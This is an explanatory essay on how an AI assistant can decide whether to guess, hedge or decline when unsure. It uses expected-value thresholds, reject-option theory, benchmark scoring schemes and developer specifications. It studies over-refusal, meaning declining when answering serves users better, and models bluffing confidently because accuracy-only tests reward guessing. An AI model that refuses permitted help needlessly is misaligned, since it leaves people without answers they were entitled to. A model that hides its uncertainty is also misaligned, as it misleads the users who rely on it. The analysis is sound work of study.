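# How an AI assistant should choose between guessing, hedging and declining when it does not know what an error would cost the user

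## The choice between guessing, hedging and declining

An AI assistant that is unsure can guess by giving its most likely answer, hedge by adding a warning to that answer, or decline to answer. The best choice for the user depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do. The assistant can partly judge the likelihood, but the harm depends on the user's circumstances, which most users do not describe.

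Suppose two people type the same question, asking how much of a certain painkiller a 20-kilogram child can safely take in a day. One is a pharmacy student revising for a test. If the answer is wrong, she may lose a mark or find the right figure in her notes that evening. The other is a carer who is about to give the drug. The assistant receives the same words and has the same knowledge in both cases, but an answer with an 85% chance of being right may be well worth giving to the student and too risky to give to the carer.

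Medicine is the most obvious case, but some errors do more harm than others in other fields too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that an invented expansion of an acronym does less damage than an invented load limit for an elevator.

### The three responses

Guessing means giving the most likely answer with no sign of doubt, even if such answers are right 99 times in 100. Hedging means giving an answer and saying, in words or numbers, how sure the assistant is. Declining means giving no answer because the assistant is not sure enough. Research papers usually call this "abstaining", and the older engineering literature calls it "rejecting".

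Declining for lack of knowledge is different from refusing a harmful request, though an assistant may word both the same way. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 research survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, separates three grounds for withholding an answer: the question has no answer or is too unclear to have one, the model is not confident enough, or the answer would conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. An assistant might withhold the painkiller dose because it is unsure of the number, or because it suspects that the asker plans an overdose. A reliable reference book would resolve only the first concern, which is the one at issue in choosing between guessing, hedging and declining.

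The same survey treats declining as a matter of degree and counts a hedged reply as partial abstention. But a hedged reply has an advantage over full abstention because it gives the user something to act on or check.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence, written p, is the assistant's probability that its answer is right. It is useful only if the assistant is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other value of p. Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with the statistician A. P. Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and the same should hold for every other figure she gives. Her forecasts can fail this test even if their average matches the share of days on which it rains.

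Any rule that relies on p fails when the assistant is poorly calibrated. Suppose a wrong answer does a user nine times as much harm as a right one does good, and the assistant assigns a probability of 0.95 to answers of which only 80% are right. It would calculate the expected value of each answer as 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = +0.5, when the actual value is 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1.

An assistant's confidence must be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, as well as calibrated, to help it decide which questions to decline. For example, an assistant that is right on 70% of all questions and assigns 0.7 to each of them is calibrated, but it can't use those scores to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

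### The confidence threshold

The error cost, L, is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. If L is 1, a wrong answer harms the user as much as a right answer would have helped. If L is 9, it takes nine right answers to make up for one wrong one. "Stakes" is the everyday word for how large L is for a particular user.

Let a right answer be worth +1, a wrong answer −L and declining 0. An answer given without any hedge is then worth, on average,

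p − L(1 − p).

This is more than zero when p/(1 − p) is greater than L, that is, when the odds in favour of the answer are better than L to 1. Solved for p, the condition is

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. It is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 for L = 1, 3 and 9 respectively. When L = 0, the threshold is zero and the assistant should always guess, which is why tests that score only accuracy reward guessing.

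Kalai and colleagues show that a reward for declining can replace a penalty for errors. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and declining t, the best strategy is the same as with a penalty of L = t/(1 − t). A test that gives 75% credit for "I don't know" therefore creates the same incentive as one that deducts three points for an error. In both, a candidate should answer when more than 75% sure. An assistant's risk tolerance, or how cautious it is, can be described by this threshold or, equivalently, by the penalty for errors that it acts on.

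The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, looked for the system that reads printed characters at the lowest expected cost. His paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the best rule for rejecting a character and derived a general relation between error and rejection rates. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits the optimal rule to the 1957 paper and the relation to the 1970 one. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, stated Chow's rule plainly. The system rejects whenever the probability of the most likely class is below a threshold, which is set by the relative costs of an error and a rejection.

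A modern version, in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), puts the threshold at 1 − λ, where λ is the loss from declining. This equals L/(1 + L), with losses measured on a different scale. Relative to the best outcome, a right answer loses 0, declining loses 1 and an error loses 1 + L. Dividing these losses by 1 + L makes the loss from an error 1 and the loss from declining λ = 1/(1 + L), so 1 − λ = L/(1 + L).

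All of this needs a value for L, and engineers have sometimes tried to do without one. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that the losses can be hard to state, for instance when an error and a rejection are measured in different physical units. One alternative is to set the highest tolerable error rate among the answers given and answer as many questions as possible. Another is to set the coverage, which is the share of questions answered, and make as few errors as possible. They proved that the best strategy has the same form whether the losses, the error limit or the coverage is specified: answer when the expected loss from an error is below some cut-off, and otherwise reject.

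An operator who demands that no more than 5% of answers be wrong has therefore implicitly set a confidence threshold for answering, and with it how many questions the assistant should leave unanswered to avoid one error. That tradeoff also depends on how difficult the questions are. If most are easy, the assistant can add many uncertain answers before the overall error rate reaches 5%, and the carer may get one of them.

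### When declining has a cost

The formula so far treats declining as free. But a user who gets no answer still needs one, and may have to search elsewhere, wait for a professional or give up. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, a benchmark that attaches a separate cost to each error, charge a model C for declining a question that it had enough information to answer. The comparison is now between p − L(1 − p) and −C, and the assistant should answer when

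p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L).

With L = 9, a penalty of C = 1 for declining lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8, and C = 2, the main setting in UtilityBench, lowers it to 0.7. The threshold falls by C/(1 + L), so the same penalty lowers it less when the stakes are higher. At L = 49, C = 2 lowers it only from 0.98 to 0.94. If C is as large as L, the assistant should answer however unsure it is, because a wrong answer leaves the user no worse off than declining would. The formula covers only questions that have an answer. When a question rests on a false premise or leaves out necessary information, Lei and colleagues give the model +1 for declining.

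With C, we can also define over-refusal as declining when answering would have served the user better in expectation. It should not be judged by single cases, because an assistant that declines at p = 0.6 will often have had the right answer, even though declining was correct at L = 9 and C = 2.

### Hedging as a middle course

A hedge changes what the user does next. Someone who reads "I think it is 400 milligrams, but I'm not certain" may look at the label before acting. Checking may catch a wrong answer, but it takes some time even when the answer is right, and a wary user may reject good advice. Hedging therefore reduces both the gain from a right answer and the harm from a wrong one.

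OpenAI has published an ordering of the outcomes. In its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ranked a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. (The ranking comes from the version of October 2025, and OpenAI has revised the document since. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, presents a text organised around five values, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.)

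An ordering does not settle when to hedge, because it fits an error cost of 0.1 as well as one of 1,000. For that it takes numbers. Suppose that a hedged right answer earns 0.8 and a hedged wrong one costs a quarter of L. These payoffs are illustrative; nobody has measured them. A hedged answer is then worth 0.8p − (L/4)(1 − p) on average. It beats declining, which again costs nothing, when

p > 0.25L/(0.8 + 0.25L),

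and a guess beats a hedge when

p > 0.75L/(0.2 + 0.75L).

At L = 9, the assistant should decline when its confidence is below about 0.74, hedge when it is between about 0.74 and 0.97, and guess only when it is higher. At L = 1, the thresholds are about 0.24 and 0.79.

| Error cost L | Threshold if hedging is not possible | Decline below | Guess above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
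| 3 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| 49 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The assistant hedges between the two borders. This middle band includes some answers it would otherwise have withheld and some it would otherwise have given without a warning. With L = 9 and p = 0.85, guessing is worth −0.5, declining 0, and hedging about +0.34.

Hedging is the best choice at some error costs only if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. In the example, a hedge keeps 80% of the benefit and 25% of the harm. If it kept the same share of both, it would only shrink the value of a guess towards zero, so guessing would be better when that value was positive and declining would be better when it was negative. A warning that users ignore changes neither the benefit nor the harm, and one that makes them discard right and wrong answers alike is no better than declining.

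The band in the table also narrows as L rises, and at L = 49 it runs only from 0.94 to 0.99. This is in tension with OpenAI's 2025 guidance, which called for more explicit statements of doubt when stakes are high. The narrowing comes from the assumption that a hedge leaves a quarter of the harm for every user. A carer who has been warned may well be more careful than a student. If the warning makes him check the label so reliably that only a fiftieth of the harm remains, the lower border at L = 49 drops from 0.94 to about 0.55. Whether an assistant should hedge or decline when an error would be serious therefore depends largely on what people do when they read a hedge.

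What the user loses when the assistant declines also explains an apparent exception in the 2025 Model Spec. OpenAI's general ranking puts no answer above a hedged wrong one. But in an example with a hard competition mathematics problem, OpenAI marked a flawed solution that names its doubtful assumption as a minor issue, and the bare reply that the question is too hard as a violation. The ranking and the example are consistent if the reader of the flawed solution loses little and the reader of the bare reply loses the whole benefit of the attempt. C is then larger than a quarter of L. For the MD5 hash of an unusual word, a string of 32 characters that a model can hardly compute without a tool, OpenAI preferred that the assistant decline and point to a tool. It marked a hedged wrong hash as a violation, and the same hash without the hedge as worse.

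### When the error cost is hidden

The designer of Chow's character reader minimised expected loss under a weighting of consequences that he had, in Chow's word, "preassigned". An AI assistant lacks this advantage because it faces many users at once, each with their own L, and Kalai and colleagues observe that users rarely specify a confidence threshold.

In a made-up population, 90% of the people who ask a certain question are like the student, with L = 1 and a threshold of 0.5. The other 10% are like the carer, with L = 49 and a threshold of 0.98. The assistant knows these proportions but cannot tell which kind of person is asking, and it is equally confident in its answer for both. The example ignores hedging for now and assumes that declining causes no loss.

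Because the value of an answer falls linearly as L rises, the assistant does best by acting on the average L, which is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 49 = 5.8. The confidence threshold for answering is therefore 5.8/6.8, or about 0.85. Averaging the thresholds instead gives about 0.55, which is too low. An assistant that answered everyone at a confidence of 0.6 would lose 1.72 per question on average, because carers make up a tenth of the askers but contribute 4.9 of the 5.8.

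The threshold of 0.85 is the best available to an assistant that treats everyone alike, but it suits neither students nor carers. At a confidence of 0.7, the assistant declines, although an answer would have gained each student 0.4 on average. At 0.9, it answers, and on average each student gains 0.8 and each carer loses 4. The average gain across everyone who asked is still 0.32.

Hedging reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the range of confidence in which hedging is best also depends on L. With the illustrative payoffs above and the average L of 5.8, that range runs from about 0.64 to 0.96. At a confidence of 0.85, an assistant should guess if the user is a student and decline if the user is a carer, but it should hedge if it can't tell which one is asking.

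An assistant that does not know how bad an error would be for the user can follow one of four policies. It can use one fixed risk tolerance for everyone, which amounts to assuming a value of L. It can infer the stakes from context, such as the wording of the question or the earlier conversation. It can ask the user about the stakes before it answers. Under these first three policies, the assistant makes the choice itself, using a value of L that it has assumed, estimated or been given. The fourth is to state its uncertainty and let the user decide, so that the person who knows L also learns p. The carer who reads that the answer has an 85% chance of being right can weigh that against what a mistake would do to the child, provided that the 85% is calibrated and that he takes it into account.

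## Using one fixed risk tolerance for everyone

Under the simplest of the four policies, the assistant's maker picks one value of L, and the assistant applies the resulting thresholds for declining and hedging to every user.

### The case for a published number

A fixed threshold gives a plain answer the same meaning for every user. If a company publishes a threshold of 0.8, a user who gets a plain answer knows the assistant thought it at least 80% likely to be right. If the threshold varied with the assistant's impression of the user, the same answer might reflect a confidence of 0.55 or 0.99, and the user couldn't tell which.

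OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) makes a more general argument for default rules. A model could in theory work out how to act in each case from broad principles, but OpenAI considers this impractical and thinks it makes the model's behaviour less predictable. OpenAI's examples are how much to explain when writing code and how to discuss politics. The argument applies at least as well to risk, where users have more reason to know in advance what the assistant will do.

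Outsiders can also audit a published rule. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, reports significant gaps, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own tests for the same purpose. A numerical threshold would be easier to check than most such rules. An auditor could ask the assistant several thousand questions with known answers, sort them by its confidence and see where it starts to decline. If the threshold is 0.8, the assistant should answer when its confidence is 0.85 and decline when it is 0.75, and slightly more than 80% of its answers just above the threshold should be right. If only 60% are, the assistant is overconfident and the published figure misleads its users.

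A fixed risk tolerance also treats users alike. The assistant doesn't have to guess from a user's spelling or vocabulary whether they are a nurse, and nobody gets a less cautious answer by claiming to be one.

A fixed risk tolerance can still differ between products. OpenAI lets developers, the businesses that build products on its models, override many of its default rules. If the risk tolerance were one of these defaults, the maker of a drug-dosing tool could raise the threshold and the maker of a quiz game could lower it. For some products, a preset value may be the only practical choice. OpenAI notes that a developer's software may read the model's output in a precise format, and that the assistant cannot know whether there is any end user besides the developer. If the output goes to a program that fills in a database, the assistant can't ask it how much harm an error would do, and the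 program may have no place for a hedge.

### The tolerance that every test implies

AI companies already work with fixed tolerances, whether or not they have chosen them, because every scoring scheme implies one. If a right answer scores R, declining D and a wrong answer W, a model gets the most points by answering when

p > (D − W)/(R − W).

| Scoring scheme | Right | Declined | Wrong | Implied threshold |
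|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Net score | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Three points off for an error | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| 90% credit for declining | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Models are usually scored on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues proved that under this scoring, declining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the question. Declining always scores zero, while at least one of the possible answers has some chance of scoring a point. Even a blind guess at a stranger's birthday earns about 1/365 of a point on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which makes an earlier version of the argument, compares language models to students who bluff in written exams. Of two otherwise similar models, one that always guesses when unsure will outscore one that admits its doubt.

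On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. OpenAI's older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. Subtracting a tenth of a point for each error would reverse the ranking.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple remedy for false answers. They had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the model judged its two answers inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while its net score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, and its net score rose from 0.02 to 0.21. Accuracy also fell and net score rose for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected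 the remedy for all four models.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user chats on a 10-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so a wrong answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

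Such scores shape assistants to the extent that developers train and select for them. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers do this at every stage, from choosing data to choosing algorithms, but their experiment measures only the incentive. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that the model can apply the matching risk tolerance.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses the net score and so implies a threshold of 0.5. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a declined question scores zero. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and only three models scored above zero at launch. The October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. The company also reports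 a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part.

In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%.

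From these figures we can work out how the leaders would fare under other tolerances. Fable 5.1 must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, since 68 − 22 = 46. Carbon's net score and hallucination rate together imply that it got about 59% right and just under 5% wrong. At L = 0, Fable 5.1 wins by 68 to 59. At L = 1, Carbon wins by 54 to 46. At L = 9, Carbon would still score about 17 and Fable 5.1 about −130. The order switches at an error cost of roughly a half. (This holds each model's answers fixed. Both might decline more often if they knew that errors cost nine points.)

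VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview led an earlier version of the test with a score of only 13. It got 54% of the questions right, but its hallucination rate was 88%, so it got about 40% of all questions wrong. The question sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but most of the improvement from 13 to 54 comes from the drop in wrong answers from about 40% to 5%. Right answers rose by only about five percentage points.

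In the Intelligence Index, its overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis does not use the net score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 1, a weight of 5%. In version 4 of the index, both had a weight of 6.25%. With accuracy a and hallucination rate h, one more answer raises the current index on average if

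p > 1/(3 − 2a − h),

whereas equal weights give 1/(2 − a − h). For a model with Carbon's results, the change of weights lowered the threshold from about 0.77 to 0.58. With Fable 5.1's results, the current formula gives a value of about 1, so that model could gain by declining almost anything it doubts. The index therefore implies different tolerances for different models, and none of them comes from an estimate of what errors cost users.

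### What developers prescribe

Since the first Model Spec in May 2024, OpenAI's public rules have ranked outcomes without setting a threshold. In its announcement that year, OpenAI listed "Express uncertainty" among the model's default behaviours. Kalai and colleagues, citing the December 2025 version, call the ranking vague. An auditor could not use it to show that an assistant declines too often or too rarely.

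The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty as part of honesty (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026), and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the document. A new section explains how the model should use past conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. Mowshowitz notes that what OpenAI calls guidelines are still weak defaults, which context can override without an explicit instruction. OpenAI's approach is therefore not strictly a fixed risk tolerance, even where it starts from a common rule.

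In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic sets no number either. It asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and it treats needless caveats and refusals that cite unlikely harms as real failures, not as a safe fallback. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic thus warns against both kinds of mistake but leaves the balance between them to the model's judgment.

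### Choosing the number

To set one risk tolerance for everyone, a company would need a rule for reducing the different amounts of harm an error could do to a single figure. Suppose that, of every 100 people who use an assistant, an error would do 1 unit of harm to 70, 4 units to 25, 19 units to four and 199 units to one. The company knows these made-up proportions, but the assistant can't tell the users apart. Assume also that declining does no harm and that the assistant does not hedge.

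If the company wants the greatest total benefit, it should use the average cost, 4.45, which gives a threshold of 0.82. The one user with a cost of 199 accounts for 1.99 of that average. Without her, the average would be about 2.5 and the threshold 0.71, so one person in a hundred noticeably raises the threshold for the other 99. Her cost is also the hardest to measure. If it were actually 999, the average would be 12.45 and the threshold 0.93.

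The company could avoid this sensitivity by using the median cost, which is 1 and gives a threshold of 0.5. But the median stays at 1 however high the largest cost is, so it doesn't reflect how much a wrong answer would hurt the users with the most to lose.

A company that knows only the range of costs can minimise the worst-case regret. A user's regret is the difference between the value of the response she got and the value of the best response for her, both taken on average at the assistant's confidence p. Let the costs lie between 0 and M. If the assistant answers, the worst case is a user with L = M, who would have been better off without the answer by M(1 − p) − p. If it declines, the worst case is a user with L = 0, who loses p. Answering has the smaller worst case, or an equal one, when M(1 − p) − p ≤ p, which means that

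p ≥ M/(M + 2).

For M = 9, the threshold is 9/11, or about 0.82. A user with L = 4.5 has the same threshold, because the rule treats everyone as if L were at the midpoint of the range. Guarding against the worst possible loss would be stricter, because the assistant would treat everyone as if L were 9 and answer only above 0.9.

The regret rule doesn't require knowing how common each cost is, but this also means that one extreme user influences it as much as a thousand would. With M = 99, the threshold is already 0.98. In the population of 100, costs run from 1 to 199, so the rule uses the midpoint, 100, which gives a threshold of 0.99.

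The next table compares the three rules in this population, assuming that the assistant is calibrated and that its confidence is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Gains are averages per question, in units of the benefit of a right answer.

| Rule | Threshold | Gain over all users | Gain for a user with L = 1 | Gain for the user with L = 199 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 0.50 | −0.18 | +0.25 | −24.5 |
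| Average cost | 0.82 | +0.09 | +0.15 | −3.2 |
| Least worst-case regret | 0.99 | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 |

Setting the threshold for the typical user is best for 70 people in 100, yet the group as a whole would do better with no assistant. The regret rule protects everyone by declining 99% of questions. Setting the threshold by the average harm from an error is best overall, but the user whom errors harm most still loses heavily. To protect herself, she would have to know that the threshold was not set for her.

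### Too cautious for most, too bold for some

The main objection to a fixed tolerance is that even the best one suits hardly anyone. At a threshold of 0.82, the assistant is too cautious for 95 of the 100 users, whose own thresholds are 0.5 and 0.8, and too bold for the other five, whose thresholds are 0.95 and 0.995. An assistant that knew how bad an error would be for each user would gain about 0.20 per question on average, compared with 0.09 for one using the best fixed threshold. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the student and the carer who ask about the painkiller.

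Defenders of the policy can reply that a developer often knows roughly who uses a product, and so can set a separate tolerance for each product. Suppose the five high-stakes users are all clinicians with their own tool, and the other 95 use a general assistant. The best threshold is then 0.98 for the clinical tool and 0.64 for the general assistant. The average gain over all 100 users rises from 0.09 to about 0.17, which recovers more than 70% of what the single threshold lost. Nobody has to answer a question about stakes, and each product still has one published number that an auditor can check.

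How much the reply helps depends on how well products separate people by error cost. The separation in this example was perfect. If the user with an error cost of 199 used the general assistant instead, its best threshold would rise from 0.64 to 0.79, and the other 95 users would lose many of the answers they had gained. A general-purpose chatbot attracts this mixture of users, and its maker can't estimate their error costs from a narrower use.

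## Inferring the stakes from context

A conversation often contains clues about how much an error would harm the user. An assistant can use them to estimate L and then apply the matching threshold.

People often infer the stakes from context. A pharmacist may answer a pupil's question about paracetamol from memory, but look up the answer for a father holding a feverish child. She can judge how serious a mistake would be without asking either of them. An assistant that does the same takes up none of the user's time and uses information that a fixed tolerance leaves out. If it finds no clues, it can assume average stakes. As long as it reads the clues correctly, it does at least as well on average as it would with one threshold for everyone. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to fill gaps from context or trusted sources first, and to question the user only if they were still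 unsure.

### The cues

Most requests carry at least one of six kinds of cue.

| Cue | Suggests a low error cost | Suggests a high error cost |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Film trivia | Drug doses |
| Stated purpose | "It's for my exam" | "I have the bottle here" |
| User's role | Novelist | Carer |
| Product | Quiz game | Dosing tool for clinics |
| Time until the user acts | Next month | Within minutes |
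| Whether the act can be undone | Draft of an email | Bank transfer |

The product is often the easiest clue to the stakes, because the developer's instructions may describe it before the user types anything. OpenAI's examples of acts that can't be undone were a financial transaction and a text meant for a user's spouse but sent to an ex.

Urgency raises both L and C, the loss from declining, because someone who must act within minutes has less time to catch an error and less time to find the answer elsewhere. With L = 49, raising C from 2 to 10 lowers the threshold from 0.94 to 0.78. An assistant that only becomes more cautious when the user is in a hurry may therefore fail people who have no other source of help.

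None of these cues should change the answer. OpenAI's 2025 rule against flattery required that the facts in a reply to an objective question stay the same however the user phrases the question. The stakes can only affect whether the assistant gives the figure and what warning it adds.

### Updating a belief about the error cost

A cue rarely makes it certain who is asking, so the assistant should treat it as evidence. In the earlier example, nine in ten askers were students with L = 1 and one in ten was a carer with L = 49, so the average L was 5.8 and the threshold was 0.85.

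Suppose 27% of carers say they have the bottle in front of them, and 2% of students say the same, perhaps because their exercise describes one. Among 1,000 askers, that makes 27 carers and 18 students, so 60% of those who mention the bottle are carers. The average error cost for this group is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 49 = 29.8, which raises the threshold to 29.8/30.8, or about 0.97.

Suppose also that 55% of students ask for the calculation as well as the figure, but only 5% of carers do. Then 495 students and 5 carers ask for both, so within this group the share of carers falls to 1%, the average L to 1.48 and the threshold to about 0.60.

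By Bayes' rule, a cue multiplies the odds that the asker is a carer rather than a student by how many times more often carers give it than students do. Mentioning the bottle multiplies the odds by 13.5, and asking for the calculation divides them by 11.

| What the asker writes | Askers in 1,000 | Share of carers | Average L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the bottle | 45 | 60% | 29.8 | 0.97 |
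| Gives neither cue | 455 | 15% | 8.2 | 0.89 |
| Asks for the calculation | 500 | 1% | 1.5 | 0.60 |

The table assumes that nobody gives both cues. The middle row shows that giving no cue is also weak evidence. Students often ask for the calculation, so someone who doesn't is a little more likely than average to be a carer.

If the assistant's confidence is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, using a single threshold gains it 0.07 per question on average. Using the two cues raises the gain to 0.13, and knowing how much an error would harm each asker would raise it to 0.23. Most of the improvement from the cues comes from the request for the calculation, which suggests an error would do little harm. That cue alone would gain the assistant 0.12, while the mention of the bottle alone would gain it 0.08. Inference therefore helps mainly by letting the assistant answer at lower confidence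 when an error would do little harm.

At a threshold of 0.60, the five carers who asked for the calculation each lose about 3.7 per question on average, compared with 0.4 under the single threshold. All these figures assume that the assistant knows how often each group gives each cue. Only experiments can show how well models judge unstated stakes.

### Two ways to misread the stakes

Suppose the assistant is 0.7 confident in its answer. If it mistakes a student for a carer and declines, the student misses an answer worth 0.4 on average. The opposite mistake is worse, because it gives a carer a harmful guess with an average loss of 14 (0.7 − 49 × 0.3 = −14).

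The same imbalance holds across all levels of confidence. Using a threshold t′ when the right one is t leads to a wrong decision whenever p lies between the two. At each such p, the mistake costs (1 + L) times the distance from p to t. Adding these costs up gives an average of

(1 + L)(t′ − t)²/2.

The gap between the two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.98, is the same for either mistake, but the loss is also proportional to 1 + L, which is 2 for the student and 50 for the carer. The loss per question is therefore 0.23 when the assistant treats a student as a carer, and 25 times as much, 5.76, when it treats a carer as a student.

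If an assistant had to treat each user as either a student or a carer, it should choose student only when it was more than 25/26, or about 96%, sure. If one user in ten were a carer, it would therefore treat everyone as a carer and be wrong about nine in ten. Acting on the average L is better because it allows thresholds between the student's and the carer's, such as 0.85.

Over-refusal can still do more harm in total if it is common enough. If only 1% of askers were carers, treating everyone as a carer would do about four times as much harm as treating everyone as a student. But a student who gets no answer knows it and can explain what the question is for or look the figure up, while a carer who gets a wrong answer with no caveat can't tell it from a correct one.

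### What OpenAI tells its models about context

When OpenAI announced the October 2026 Model Spec, it said that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an account of the changes by the German technology site KIberblick, a model should not use memories, files or other context just because they are available. It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, has been misunderstood by the model or would reach the wrong audience. A request made once, in a particular situation, does not count as a lasting preference unless the user says so.

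This caution matters for stakes because they depend on the question as much as on the person. A user who said in March that she was studying pharmacy may have a sick child in November. The memory is accurate, but if the assistant relies on it to lower its threshold for answering, it will underestimate the stakes, which is the more serious of the two mistakes.

The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says OpenAI also wants its models to carry over preferences and corrections so that users don't have to repeat themselves, while keeping what the user said separate from what the model inferred. According to KIberblick, inferred preferences may never override explicit instructions from the same or a higher level of authority. For example, if the maker of a dosing tool has told the model to answer only when it is very sure, the model can't relax that rule because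 a user sounds like a student.

When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent pays invoices automatically but checks with the user before paying one whose bank details have changed.

The guidance takes the consequences of a mistake into account but doesn't explain how to set a threshold from context. It is mainly about what people want, and the student and the carer both want the right dose. Their purposes differ, and a model that identifies the purpose has good evidence about L, but it must still estimate how large L is and decide how much weight to give a one-in-ten chance that the asker is a carer. The invoice is an easy case because changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism of the new examples in general, that many have obvious answers and don't teach the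 model what to do in hard cases.

### Most drug questions may come from students

A question's subject is the easiest cue to build a rule on, and OpenAI has built one. Under the 2025 Model Spec, models had to give information on legal, medical and financial matters, leave definitive advice to professionals, and add a short disclaimer. When a user reported dizziness on standing up, the approved reply named the most likely cause, listed others and explained when to see a doctor. Replying only "You have orthostatic hypotension" violated the rule. A medical student who wanted the condition's name for an essay would have got the same reply as a patient.

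Critics can object that the subject of a question is weak evidence of an individual's stakes. If the assistant assumed that every drug question came from a carer, it would decline at a confidence of 0.9. With 900 students and 100 carers asking, the students would lose 0.8 each, or 720 in total, while the carers would be spared a total loss of 400. A harmless-sounding subject can also hide high stakes, as when a lawyer needs a film's release date for a court filing.

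The objection defeats a rule that treats all medical questions as high-stakes, but a question's subject is still a useful starting point. If even a small share of the people who ask about a drug are carers, the assistant has reason to be more cautious than if they were all students. A company can estimate such shares for a whole subject by sampling users, which is much easier than working out the stakes for one stranger. The question's purpose, timing and other details can then raise or lower the estimated stakes.

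### Unequal treatment

Inference can also treat people unequally, even when it is statistically accurate. Suppose that women and men ask the painkiller question equally often, and that carers make up 15% of the women and 5% of the men. An assistant that took sex into account would use a confidence threshold of 0.89 for women and 0.77 for men. At a confidence of 0.85, it would answer a male student but decline to answer a female student who had typed the same words for the same reason. Male carers would also be worse off than female carers, losing about 1.1 per question on average against 0.2, because the assistant would answer them when its confidence was too low.

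In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told models to consider relevant context, ignore irrelevant details and show no preference based on protected traits unless the law or the context required it. Neither developers nor users could override this. In OpenAI's example, a proof of the Pythagorean theorem must get the same mark whether the student's name is Mike or Maria.

Defenders of inference lose little by accepting this limit. In the example, using sex raises the average gain by only 0.01, while the two cues about the situation raise it by 0.05. An assistant could therefore consider what the user is about to do and disregard who the user seems to be. The two are hard to separate in practice, because spelling, dialect and vocabulary carry information about class and nationality, and a model may respond to them without anyone intending it. Roles are even harder to separate, since being a nurse is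 a personal detail that directly affects what an error would do. Auditors can at least test for the most obvious failures by changing the name or dialect in a question and checking whether the assistant still answers.

### Silent inferences

When the assistant mistakes a carer for a student, it gives him a figure that it would have withheld had it known what he was about to do. Nothing in the reply shows this, so he has no reason to suspect the mistake and can't correct it.

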